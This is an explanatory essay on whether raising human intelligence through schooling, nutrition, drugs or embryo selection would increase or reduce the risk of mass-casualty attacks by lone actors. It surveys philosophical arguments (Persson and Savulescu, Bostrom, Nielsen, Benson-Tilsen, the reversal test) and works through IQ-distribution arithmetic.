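# Enhanced human intelligence and the risk of mass-casualty attacks by individuals

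## What enhanced intelligence and agential risk mean

Cognitive enhancement means any intervention that improves people's ability to solve problems by thinking, including schooling, iodised salt, stimulant drugs and choosing embryos by their genes. Philosophers and researchers on catastrophic risk disagree about how it would affect the danger from lone actors (people who plan and carry out an attack without an organisation's direction) and very small independent cells. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it would put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach. Others expect a smarter population to commit less violence, catch more plots and build better defences. Much of the disagreement depends on how large the enhancement is, who receives it, and how large a disaster is being considered.

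### Intelligence and IQ

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours strong enhancement, defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems where the limiting factor is thought, as opposed to muscle or money. This workable definition comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on how human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make a disaster from advanced AI more likely.

Psychologists usually measure intelligence with IQ tests, scaled so that the population's mean score is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Scores follow a bell curve. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 above 130, and one in 740 above 145. An IQ score shows where a person ranks in the population, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

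Benson-Tilsen counts wisdom, good judgement, creativity and steadiness under stress as parts of intelligence, but concedes that IQ captures only some of what goes into solving problems. The definition excludes kindness, determination and conscientiousness. This matters for violence because a long and dangerous project may fail from lack of patience as easily as from lack of intelligence, and a drug or selection on a genetic score that raises IQ may not affect patience. Since IQ doesn't measure kindness or conscientiousness either, this also weakens any quick inference from higher IQ to better behaviour.

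### How much each method adds

Ordinary measures account for most of the observed gains in intelligence. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds 1 to 5 IQ points. Removing a deficiency can do more. In a 2005 review of Chinese studies, Ming Qian and colleagues found that children in severely iodine-deficient areas scored about 12 points below children with enough iodine. In the same year, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues linked a rise in a child's blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre to a loss of about 4 points. Countries that have iodised their salt and banned leaded petrol have already made most of these gains, but others have not.

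Drugs do little to improve cognition in healthy adults. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found average improvements on cognitive tests of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate. On an IQ scale, those gains would be about 2 and 3 points, and there is no reason to think they outlast the dose.

Embryo selection works differently, because it changes who is born. A couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and ends up with several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of each and computes a polygenic score, a weighted sum of a great many genetic variants that each correlate very slightly with test results. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. A short formula gives the expected gain over an average embryo:

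gain ≈ i × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of IQ among full siblings, about 10.6 points if siblings' scores correlate at one half, and r is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ among those siblings. The term i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws exceeds the average, which is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Because i grows slowly, a more predictive polygenic score helps more than additional embryos once a couple has a handful.

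Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated ten million couples, assuming that predicted IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Implanting the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points on average, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their table. The gain was about 4 points for the best of two and about 24 for the best of a thousand. These gains require a genetic score that explains half of the IQ differences between siblings, which nobody had in 2014 and nobody has now. In the abstract of their preprint, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted in *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom forecast effects that were significant "but likely not drastic" over the next 50 years.

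Companies now sell embryo selection for predicted intelligence. One of them, Nucleus Genomics, a New York firm funded by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find …*). Its newest model reads some 7 million genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the model explained roughly 19% of the cognitive variation within families in a test on about 40,000 siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database. The 14-point gap the company advertises is the expected IQ difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one gains half that, 7.2 points by the company's own estimate, which matches the formula's result for a score that explains 19% of the variation. With five embryos, the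 projected gain falls to 5.4 points. These IQ figures all come from models, and nobody has yet tested grown children whose parents selected them in this way.

Outside estimates are somewhat lower. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated 100,000 families and estimated a gain of 6 points from ten embryos, deliberately assuming the best predictor that current methods could produce. Komando cites another outside estimate of about 5 points. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* describes an academic score that explained 12% of the variance in general ability at age 25. The formula gives a gain of between 5 and 6 points for that score, but only if it works as well among siblings as among strangers, and scores for cognitive traits generally do not.

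The gain shrinks further when the top-ranked embryo does not survive freezing or fails to implant. The essayist Gwern modelled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With the scores available in 2016, they reduced a theoretical gain of 3 points to less than 1 in real groups of IVF patients. Better scores have since raised the theoretical gain, but patients still lose embryos. For 2026, a gain of about 5 points seems a fair expectation for a couple with ten healthy embryos, and less for most couples.

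The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents US fertility specialists, rejected selecting embryos for nonmedical traits in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) and wants even polygenic disease screening confined to supervised research. In September 2026, the advertising industry's self-regulator told Nucleus to change or drop claims that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest future IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, urges policymakers to consider a ban but expects the practice to spread anyway because parents want the traits.

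Two other methods could in theory raise intelligence much more. One is iterated embryo selection, which would repeat the selection many times without waiting for anyone to grow up. In each round, scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and cross those to make new embryos. In a 2018 article for Slate, Torres, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, cites Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that ten rounds could add up to 130 IQ points. Adding 130 points to an average IQ of 100 gives 230, but an IQ of about 195 would be the highest among eight billion people. A score of 230 therefore corresponds to no ability that anyone has observed, and the genetic effects may not keep adding up so far from the normal range. The practical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the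 first birth from such cells by 2033, according to the reference entry *Iterated embryo selection*.

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, and later generations inherit the changes. Scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Intelligence is a poor target for editing because thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, researchers mostly know which variants predict test scores but not which ones affect them, and, as Gwern points out, every added edit risks damage elsewhere in the genome. No one has observed a gain in intelligence from either method.

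### Agents and tools

Agential risk is the risk that an agent will cause a catastrophe, either intentionally ("terror") or by mistake ("error"). Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, criticized scholars for cataloguing dangerous technologies at length while paying almost no attention to who might use them. An agential catastrophe requires both an agent, which Torres defines as anything able to choose its own actions, and a tool, which is any technology an agent could use for its ends.

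Torres illustrates the pairing with two imaginary worlds. In one, a species that almost never resorts to violence has many technologies that could wipe it out. In the other, a warlike species has only one. The second world is more likely to destroy itself, although counting the technologies alone would make the first look far more dangerous. Accidents still threaten the first world, and Torres thinks far more agents could cause an existential disaster by accident than would cause one on purpose.

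Enhancement changes the agents, and it also changes the tools if cleverer scientists invent them sooner. A forecast that adjusts one and holds the other fixed will therefore go wrong.

### How large a catastrophe

Writers on this subject tend not to distinguish between disasters of very different sizes. A mass-casualty attack kills or injures dozens to thousands of people, but the surrounding society continues to function. For example, Timothy McVeigh's 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which an accomplice helped him prepare, killed 168 people.

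*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) defines a civilisational disaster as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people, some seven million times the death toll of the Oklahoma City bombing, though humanity could still recover from a disaster of that size.

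Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe. Torres uses the term for both extinction and permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never regain what they lost. Evidence about disasters of one size is a poor guide to disasters of another. A measure that prevents most bombings may do nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, and a person who wants to kill a crowd seldom wants to kill everyone.

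### Ability, motive and defence

Higher intelligence could affect mass-casualty attacks by individuals in three ways. It could make attackers more capable, since some would-be killers may fail only because they cannot solve the technical problems. It could change people's motives, since better reasoning might weaken fanaticism or widen sympathy, but might also sharpen a grievance. It could also make defenders more capable, such as analysts who spot plots and laboratories that develop vaccines. Torres's pairing of agent and tool does not treat defenders separately, though the outcome depends on them as much as on the agent and the tool.

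In the Slate article, Torres finds that some of these effects could reduce the risk and others could increase it. Enhancement might make some extremists more open-minded, but it could also teach malicious people more about how to kill and give many of them the means sooner. Torres is more hopeful about error, because people with higher IQs tend to have fewer accidents and better health.

### Everyone, or a few

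How a gain is spread across a population matters as much as its size. The capability threshold is the level of ability a person would need to carry out a mass-casualty attack, given the technology of the time. For any assumed threshold, we can use the bell curve to calculate how many people per million are above it. The figures here compare a population in which everyone gains 5 points with one in which a random person in every thousand gains 30.

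| IQ threshold | Today | Everyone gains 5 | One in 1,000 gains 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22,800 | 47,800 | 23,200 |
| 145 | 1,350 | 3,830 | 1,510 |
| 160 | 32 | 123 | 54 |
| 175 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The small gain for everyone, though too small to notice in any one person, nearly triples the number of people with IQs above 145. The large gain for a few barely changes that number. It produces more people than the universal gain only above a cutoff of about 175, where the bell curve is unreliable. Nobody knows where the capability threshold lies or whether IQ is the right scale for it, and almost everyone counted in these columns would be harmless or a potential defender.

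The available methods fall on different sides of this divide. Schooling, iodine and lead removal reach whole populations. Embryo selection reaches few people, and slowly. About 2% of American babies come from IVF, so if every one of them gained 5 points, the average for their generation would rise by a tenth of a point. They would not be adults until the 2040s. For now, access also depends on money, and D'Agostino (2026) notes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford.

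Some people hope to avoid the problem by offering enhancement only to those of good character. Benson-Tilsen thinks such restrictions are largely unworkable and ethically fraught, and assumes that any effective method will eventually be available to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

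## The case that smarter populations raise the risk

The best-known version of this case dates from 2008. Persson and Savulescu later restated it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, a reply to the bioethicist John Harris. They conclude that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse" because it makes the misuse of powerful weapons more likely. They argue that cognitive enhancement adds to this danger by speeding up science, at least until there is an effective means of moral enhancement (improving people's motives).

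### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The argument begins with the claim that it is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Most drivers could kill several people on any given day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. To save a life, a person has to come across someone in danger and be able to remove the danger. Harris offered the counterexample of a Mr Schuringa, who stopped a terrorist attack, but Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are rare and beyond anyone's control. They likewise argue that a well-off person could save perhaps 1,350 lives by giving to the best aid agencies, but only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the agencies.

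Smallpox is a harder test of the claim that killing is easier than saving lives, because eradicating a disease goes on saving lives. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization's campaign against it ran from 1967 to 1977, had to reach every country, and relied on a vaccine that took medical research to develop. Persson and Savulescu think that spreading the disease deliberately could kill as many people faster and with less medical knowledge. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes almost any card.

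This seems right, but it concerns opportunities to kill, which most people never take. Pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, as Persson and Savulescu themselves observe, but laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Killing has also always been easier than saving lives, so the asymmetry alone can't make the future more dangerous than the past.

In the middle of the last century, nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons and other technologies to give comparable power to many more people this century, "perhaps millions". They don't explain how they arrived at that number.

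The risk also depends on population size, because even if almost nobody wants to kill on a vast scale, a large enough population will contain someone who does. If only one person in 100 million had such a wish, a population of eight billion would include 80 of them. Harris objected that incompetent people with access to weapons that can kill on this scale are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they concentrated on malice because they wanted to argue for moral enhancement.

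Finally, a single attack might be enough to cause what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris pointed out that a good person can save the world by killing a madman with a doomsday machine as quickly as the madman can destroy it, but that rescue lasts only until the next madman or the next asteroid. Small yearly risks therefore add up. If the chance of Ultimate Harm were 1% a year, the chance of it happening within a century would be 63%.

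Very few attacks are irreversible in this sense, so the point is a reason to fear extinction but adds little reason to fear ordinary mass-casualty attacks.

Harris read Persson and Savulescu as rejecting science and enhancement as a whole, which they deny. They went further in a later paper, speculating that technological development has been bad on balance since it first made Ultimate Harm possible, and will remain so until people can handle it responsibly. Even so, they don't want to stop cognitive enhancement, because finding a means of moral enhancement would require scientific progress, as Fenton had argued against them in *The perils of failing to enhance*.

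### Faster science and abler attackers

Enhancement could raise the danger by speeding up science for everyone, so that a would-be killer of ordinary ability could get better weapons. It could also make the would-be killer more able, even if science did not advance. The two are easy to confuse, but Persson and Savulescu's stated conclusion is about faster science.

Faster science is a danger only if enhancement speeds up research, the extra discoveries help attackers more than defenders (or help them sooner), and someone wants to use them in an attack. A few thousand researchers with enhanced intelligence might be enough to create this danger. The attackers would not need to be enhanced, so keeping enhancement away from dangerous people would offer no protection. The danger could be slow to arrive, though, because children born from selected embryos would take 25 years or more to become working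 scientists, and their discoveries would take longer still to become cheap.

The worry about more capable attackers assumes instead that some people who already want to kill on a large scale fail because they aren't clever enough, that enhancement would reach some of them, and that it wouldn't change their motives. If attackers mostly lack materials, patience or helpers, a higher IQ would help them little. The worry about faster science would still apply, because new technology can reduce the need for materials and helpers.

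*HIA and X-risk part 2* is about the danger from AI, but it adds a reason to fear abler people in general, which is that IQ can rise without wisdom. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The child would do little damage with an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous without it. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that society's ways of instilling values, detecting lies and punishing bad behaviour might work less well on people far outside the normal range. The essay collects possible objections to enhancement, not all of which its author believes. These two objections are stronger against the gains of 30 to 50 IQ points that Benson-Tilsen has in mind than against gains of 5.

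### Easy nukes

Faster science could lead to disaster even if people stayed exactly as they are. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* illustrates this with a thought experiment that starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if making one had taken only a battery, a piece of glass and some metal.

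If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Before long, an inventive science student could have worked it out. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

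Bostrom calls this kind of situation a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely through the actions of the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The definition assumes that the world stays in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, with limited policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives. One of his proposed ways out of that condition is far more surveillance.

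A more destructive technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to produce. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in a world where five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device with a year's work. If the same effort could produce a biological agent capable of killing billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

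When a single attack can't bring down civilisation, the number of attackers matters. It can be written as a product:

expected attackers = N × w

N is the number of people able to carry out an attack, and w is the share of them who are willing. If 100 million people were able and one in a million were willing, there would be 100 attackers. Bostrom argues that w is never quite zero for any act, however cruel or self-defeating, so a large enough N almost guarantees that somebody will try.

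The thought experiment changes the technology but keeps the population fixed, even though how easy a task is depends on who attempts it. A project that would take five semi-skilled people a year might be within the reach of one very able person, so a technology that is not a Type-1 vulnerability today could become one in a more intelligent population. This applies only where skill is the obstacle. Greater intelligence would not enable individuals to build nuclear weapons, for example, because fissile material would still be scarce.

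Bostrom regards it as an open question whether there is an undiscovered technology like easy nukes, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there is none.

### Recipes for ruin

The scientist Michael Nielsen is more pessimistic. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he describes science as a force "democratizing Armageddon". Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway but did not threaten humanity, and Nielsen asks how much more damage such a person could do as technology advances. He calls the worst case a "recipe for ruin", a simple and inexpensive procedure that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

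Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people are likely to find one eventually, because deep knowledge is useful for both good and bad purposes and nobody can foresee what it will make possible. Admiral William Leahy, the senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Whether a discovery amounts to a recipe for ruin depends on circumstances. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and a new weapon is less dangerous if a defence against it already exists.

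Nielsen (2025) applies the argument to human enhancement in *ASI existential risk*, though his main subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. He thinks that brain implants or genetic engineering, which some people hope would help humans cope with ASI, would probably make recipes for ruin more likely. In his view, the danger comes from greater intellectual capability, whether in brains or computers, because it gives people access to catastrophic technologies.

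In the 2024 essay, Nielsen says he expects someone to find a recipe for ruin, but he offers this as an opinion. He doesn't argue for it in detail because he thinks that would mean conveying a whole culture and would be far longer than the rest of the essay. He suspects that people's views depend on their training, since physicists and chemists have more feeling than economists for what might lie hidden in the physical world. He also writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave the problem to later generations, because humanity has coped surprisingly well so far. The speed of change alarms him, but embryo selection on today's scale is very slow by comparison.

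### A falling IQ threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expressed the same fear in his "Moore's Law for Mad Science", which holds that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* explains that this is a tongue-in-cheek reference to Moore's law, a forecast of how quickly the number of transistors on a chip would grow.

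The forum post *open problems in the law of mad science* takes Yudkowsky's joke seriously and generalises it, leaving open how many points the threshold falls and over how many years. Bostrom asks what would happen if a weapon of mass destruction became cheap and easy to make, but Yudkowsky's law makes the stronger claim that the IQ needed is already falling. The post lists what the law leaves unclear, including whether the rate has been constant through history and what determines it, which the post tentatively suggests is mostly economic growth. It is also unknown whether the threshold is now 150 or 250, or whether any single person could destroy the world at all.

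Yudkowsky's law has faults, but it can be used to compare enhancement with ordinary technical progress. Raising everyone's IQ by one point puts as many people above the threshold as lowering the threshold by one point. Under the law, the threshold falls by one point every 1.5 years, so a 15-point gain for everyone is equivalent to 22.5 years of technical progress, and a 5-point gain to seven and a half years. Embryo selection today could add at most a tenth of a point to a generation's average, which is equivalent to less than two months. If the law held, technical progress would eventually put as many people above the threshold anyway, and enhancement would make this happen sooner.

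The bell curve gives the number of people involved. If M is the population's mean IQ, T is the threshold and the standard deviation is 15, then

share above the threshold = 1 − Φ((T − M) / 15)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The table shows what happens when the mean rises from 100 to 115.

| IQ threshold | Share above it, mean 100 | Share above it, mean 115 | Increase |
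|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 16% | 50% | 3 times |
| 130 | 2.28% | 16% | 7 times |
| 145 | 0.135% | 2.28% | 17 times |
| 160 | 0.003% | 0.135% | 43 times |

A rise in average intelligence multiplies the number of people above a high threshold more than the number above a low one, because the distribution of intelligence falls off proportionally faster towards the top. So if mass killing takes rare ability, a general rise in intelligence could greatly increase the number of people capable of it.

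The absolute increase in attackers, however, is larger when the threshold is lower. If the world has eight billion people with a mean IQ of 100, and one in a million of those above the threshold is willing to attack, the 15-point gain raises the number of attackers from about 11 to 182 with a threshold of 145. With a threshold of 115, the number rises from about 1,270 to 4,000. But a world with 1,270 people able and willing to cause a catastrophe would be in grave danger even without enhancement. Since no such catastrophe has happened, either the threshold is well above 115 or willing people are much rarer than one in a million.

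These results depend on several assumptions, including that intelligence follows a normal curve. Few people score above 145, so tests measure that range poorly, and small changes in the curve greatly change the number of people in it. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader estimated that 11 million people worldwide are above 145 if the mean is 100, but only 1 million if it is 90.

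The table's figures are also based on everyone gaining equally. Adding iodine and removing lead mostly help children who would otherwise have been deficient or poisoned, and many of them would remain far below an IQ of 145. Embryo selection reaches too few people to come close to the table's figures. If the 2% of American babies born through IVF all gained 5 points, the share of their generation above 145 would rise by about 4%, compared with a 17-fold rise in the table.

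Finally, the table uses a sharp threshold, so a person with an IQ of 144 always fails and one with 146 can succeed. Real tasks are unlikely to work that way. If the chance of being capable of an attack instead rose gradually, from 16% at an IQ of 130 to 50% at 145 and 84% at 160, the same 15-point gain would multiply the number of capable people by a little under 5. The step from capable people to attackers also assumes that willingness is equally common at every level of intelligence, before and after enhancement, which is one of the main points in dispute.

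### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he says he has yet to see a data series that shows small groups doing more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

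This is a problem for Yudkowsky's law. If the IQ needed to destroy the world had been falling steadily for decades, we would expect individuals to have caused larger and larger disasters. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows a single discovery to change the situation suddenly. A chart of the power of bombs up to 1940, for example, would not have predicted the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. But the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any historical evidence against the hypothesis, and the probability of such a discovery remains a guess.

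Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly when they start from extreme and unlikely scenarios, which are very hard to weigh against each other. With enhancement, someone who imagines a brilliant loner engineering a plague should also imagine a brilliant researcher stopping one, and nobody knows which is more likely. Persson and Savulescu could answer that the plague matters more because it might end humanity, while no researcher can save humanity permanently, but that answer again works only for the very largest catastrophes.

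Another objection is that institutions deal with dangers as they arise, as governments did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response to his scenario of an engineered pandemic and expects the approach to work well in the short term. He thinks it will fail if capabilities grow faster than institutions can adapt.

Persson and Savulescu warned in 2008 that cognitive enhancement by traditional means alone might soon allow "a single satanic character" to wipe out all life. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, Ronald Bailey replies that traditional enhancement has been under way for a long time and violence has fallen. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. Wars between countries fell from an average of six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the new millennium, and England's murder rate fell from 24 per 100,000 people in 1300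 to 0.6.

If IQ scores follow a bell curve, a 22-point gain would have multiplied the share of Americans scoring above 145 on the 1932 scale by about 46, and no wave of mass killings by geniuses followed. Psychologists doubt that the whole rise in scores reflected better problem-solving, so the share of people with that level of ability probably grew much less. Murder and war rates are also a poor guide to the rarest attackers, because a society could become 40 times less murderous and still contain one person who wants to kill millions. Even so, Bailey's figures make it harder to believe that smarter people would bring disaster without some new technology that lets one person carry out a mass killing.

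## The case that smarter populations lower the risk

Bailey argued only that rising intelligence had done no visible harm. A stronger claim is that greater intelligence would make catastrophes less likely. Anders Sandberg, the researcher whose index of weapons Hanson quotes, proposed cognitive enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk. In 2009, users of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the future of AI, debated whether enhancement would do so.

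### The 2009 debate

Supporters emphasised the benefits to people other than the one enhanced. One argued that if everybody became 1% smarter, hardly anyone would notice in daily life, yet the economy might grow by a few per cent and governments might improve. People might even prefer to let others take an enhancement drug, with its side effects, and share in the results. Opponents often fear that the rich would use enhancement to get richer, but this assumes that the gains go mainly to the user.

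Sandberg's evidence for better government was a 2008 study by Heiner Rindermann of how education and intelligence relate to democracy, the rule of law and political liberty in different countries. Critics in the debate suspected that such comparisons mostly reflect differences in wealth, or reverse cause and effect. For example, one study of American states estimated IQ from schoolchildren's test results, which may be higher in well-governed states because those states run better schools.

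Another objection was that attack is easier than defence. Building a bomb takes less skill than protecting people from one, so an equal gain in ability would favour the attacker. A supporter replied that the ability to attack does not always lead to an attack. Several countries have had nuclear weapons for decades without fighting a nuclear war, because each expects to be destroyed in return. The supporter called this an IQ test that every nuclear power had so far passed, and jokingly proposed an experiment in which scientists give nuclear weapons to a sample of despots, enhance half of them, and count the explosions from the Moon.

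Fear of retaliation restrains governments, but another commenter pointed out that it would not restrain someone who secretly built an Earth-destroying bomb in a basement. It also would not deter the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. For lone attackers, the supporter's reply works only if smarter people are less inclined to kill, or if others stop those who try.

One participant noted that the worst deliberate disasters, such as genocides, came from whole societies going wrong and seldom from individuals who broke the rules. If enhancement made societies more resilient, that would be a reason to support it. This may well be right, but it is about governments and has little bearing on lone attackers. Another commenter made the more useful point that enhancement increases both the danger from some people and the power of others to reduce it, and that this alone doesn't show which effect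 is larger.

### Benson-Tilsen's arguments

Benson-Tilsen, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), gives reasons to think the protective effects are larger. The essay is about existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He expects AGI to kill everyone if anyone builds it without first learning to control its aims. He doesn't discuss lone attackers, and only some of his arguments apply to them.

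One argument concerns who has access to enhancement. He observes that societies usually work by having a large moral majority restrain the few who deviate from it. If only a small group had access to enhancement, deviants might capture it and escape control, or the group itself might start to deviate. If everyone had access, the majority would become better at restraining deviants and might also form better moral opinions.

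Almost everyone opposes mass murder, so well-meaning people outnumber dangerous ones by even more here than in the case of AI. If one person in a million is willing to attack, making everyone smarter also makes the other 999,999 smarter. But they can restrain only the people they can identify, and a lone attacker may give little warning, whereas an AI company with large data centres is easy to find. Most of those 999,999 people will never come near a plot, so their added intelligence protects the public only if some of it helps the police, laboratories and others who can put it to use.

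Benson-Tilsen agrees with Persson and Savulescu that doing harm is easier than doing good, but draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, whereas a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Benson-Tilsen thinks a shortage of ideas holds back good projects more than bad ones because good outcomes need more knowledge, so extra brainpower should help good projects more.

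This argument is convincing for simple violence, since a person who can already kill several people with a car gains little from a higher IQ. But no individual has ever killed millions, and lack of ability may be one reason. If so, attackers are short of ideas too, and defenders wouldn't necessarily gain more just because causing harm is generally easier than preventing it.

He adds that there is often only one chance to achieve a good outcome. The makers of AGI would have to get it right the first time, whereas people who merely want a large effect can fail and try again. Lone attackers, however, often get only one attempt. A failed bomber usually ends up dead or in prison, while investigators study the attack and improve the defences. But defenders also have only one chance when the first successful attack could destroy civilisation.

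Benson-Tilsen also expects a more intelligent society to be richer and therefore less reckless. He argues that people want AGI partly because it might cure diseases, so they would have less reason to risk building it if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer. This argument does not apply to people who intend mass killing, because they are not seeking cures.

His speculation about unhappy clever children is more relevant. He suspects that bullying, bad schooling and a lack of equals push some of them towards reckless projects, though he doesn't know whether this is true of 4% or 40% of them. A richer society with more clever children could teach them better, and they could make more friends. If isolation and grievance also lead some people to violence, the same changes might prevent a few attacks. But wealth doesn't always prevent them, since Norway was one of the richest countries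 in the world when Breivik attacked it.

Smarter people might also see danger sooner. Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so Benson-Tilsen thinks they would be more likely to stop if they understood the consequences better. He concedes that even very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs. In Torres's terms, this argument is about error. It would apply equally to a biologist planning a risky experiment, but not to someone who understands the consequences and wants them.

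Benson-Tilsen sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who say that enhancement would increase risk. He argues that if society reliably turned greater ability into disaster, these people should be spending their time finding out why and fixing it. Persson and Savulescu can answer that they want research into improving people's motives. In *New cause area* (2026), Benson-Tilsen still considers enhancement likely to reduce existential risk but adds, "I'm not sure".

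### The reversal test

His shortest argument is a version of the reversal test. Bostrom and Toby Ord, also a philosopher, designed the test in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They describe a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred what they already had, and so did nearly as many of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

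The test has four steps:

1. Someone thinks that increasing some quantity, such as average intelligence, would make things worse.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would make things better.
3. If the answer is no, that person must believe that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that both a little more and a little less would be worse.
4. Most possible levels are not local optima, so the person should explain why the present one is. Without a good explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

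Benson-Tilsen applies the test to existential risk. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best, so greater intelligence would probably reduce the risk. He says this is not a proof.

Lower intelligence might reduce the risk of attacks by individuals. If everyone lost 15 IQ points, the number of people above 145 would fall from about 1,350 per million to 32, and science would slow down. Police and vaccine researchers would become less capable too, but someone could still consistently believe that catastrophic attacks would become rarer. On that view, the danger rises with intelligence, so the present level is not the best one, and there is no need to explain why it would happen to be. Persson and Savulescu's speculation about technological development comes close to this position.

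Someone can hold this view without wanting to make anyone less intelligent, because intelligence has so many other benefits. The reversal test is therefore much stronger when applied to the overall value of intelligence, as Bostrom and Ord apply it. They mention the fear that smarter people would invent more destructive weapons, but reply that smarter people would also be better at dealing with pandemics and noticing threats that nobody has yet understood. They think reducing overall risk might turn out to be a strong reason to enhance intelligence as soon as possible.

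They also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or most of the other benefits, nor could it have foreseen nuclear weapons.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In it, a poison that nobody can remove from the water supply will cause everyone mild brain damage, but a new gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by enough to make up for it. Surely people should accept the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before the disaster. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Yet the outcome is the same as if people had taken the therapy when there was no poison, so it is hard to see why taking it then would be bad.

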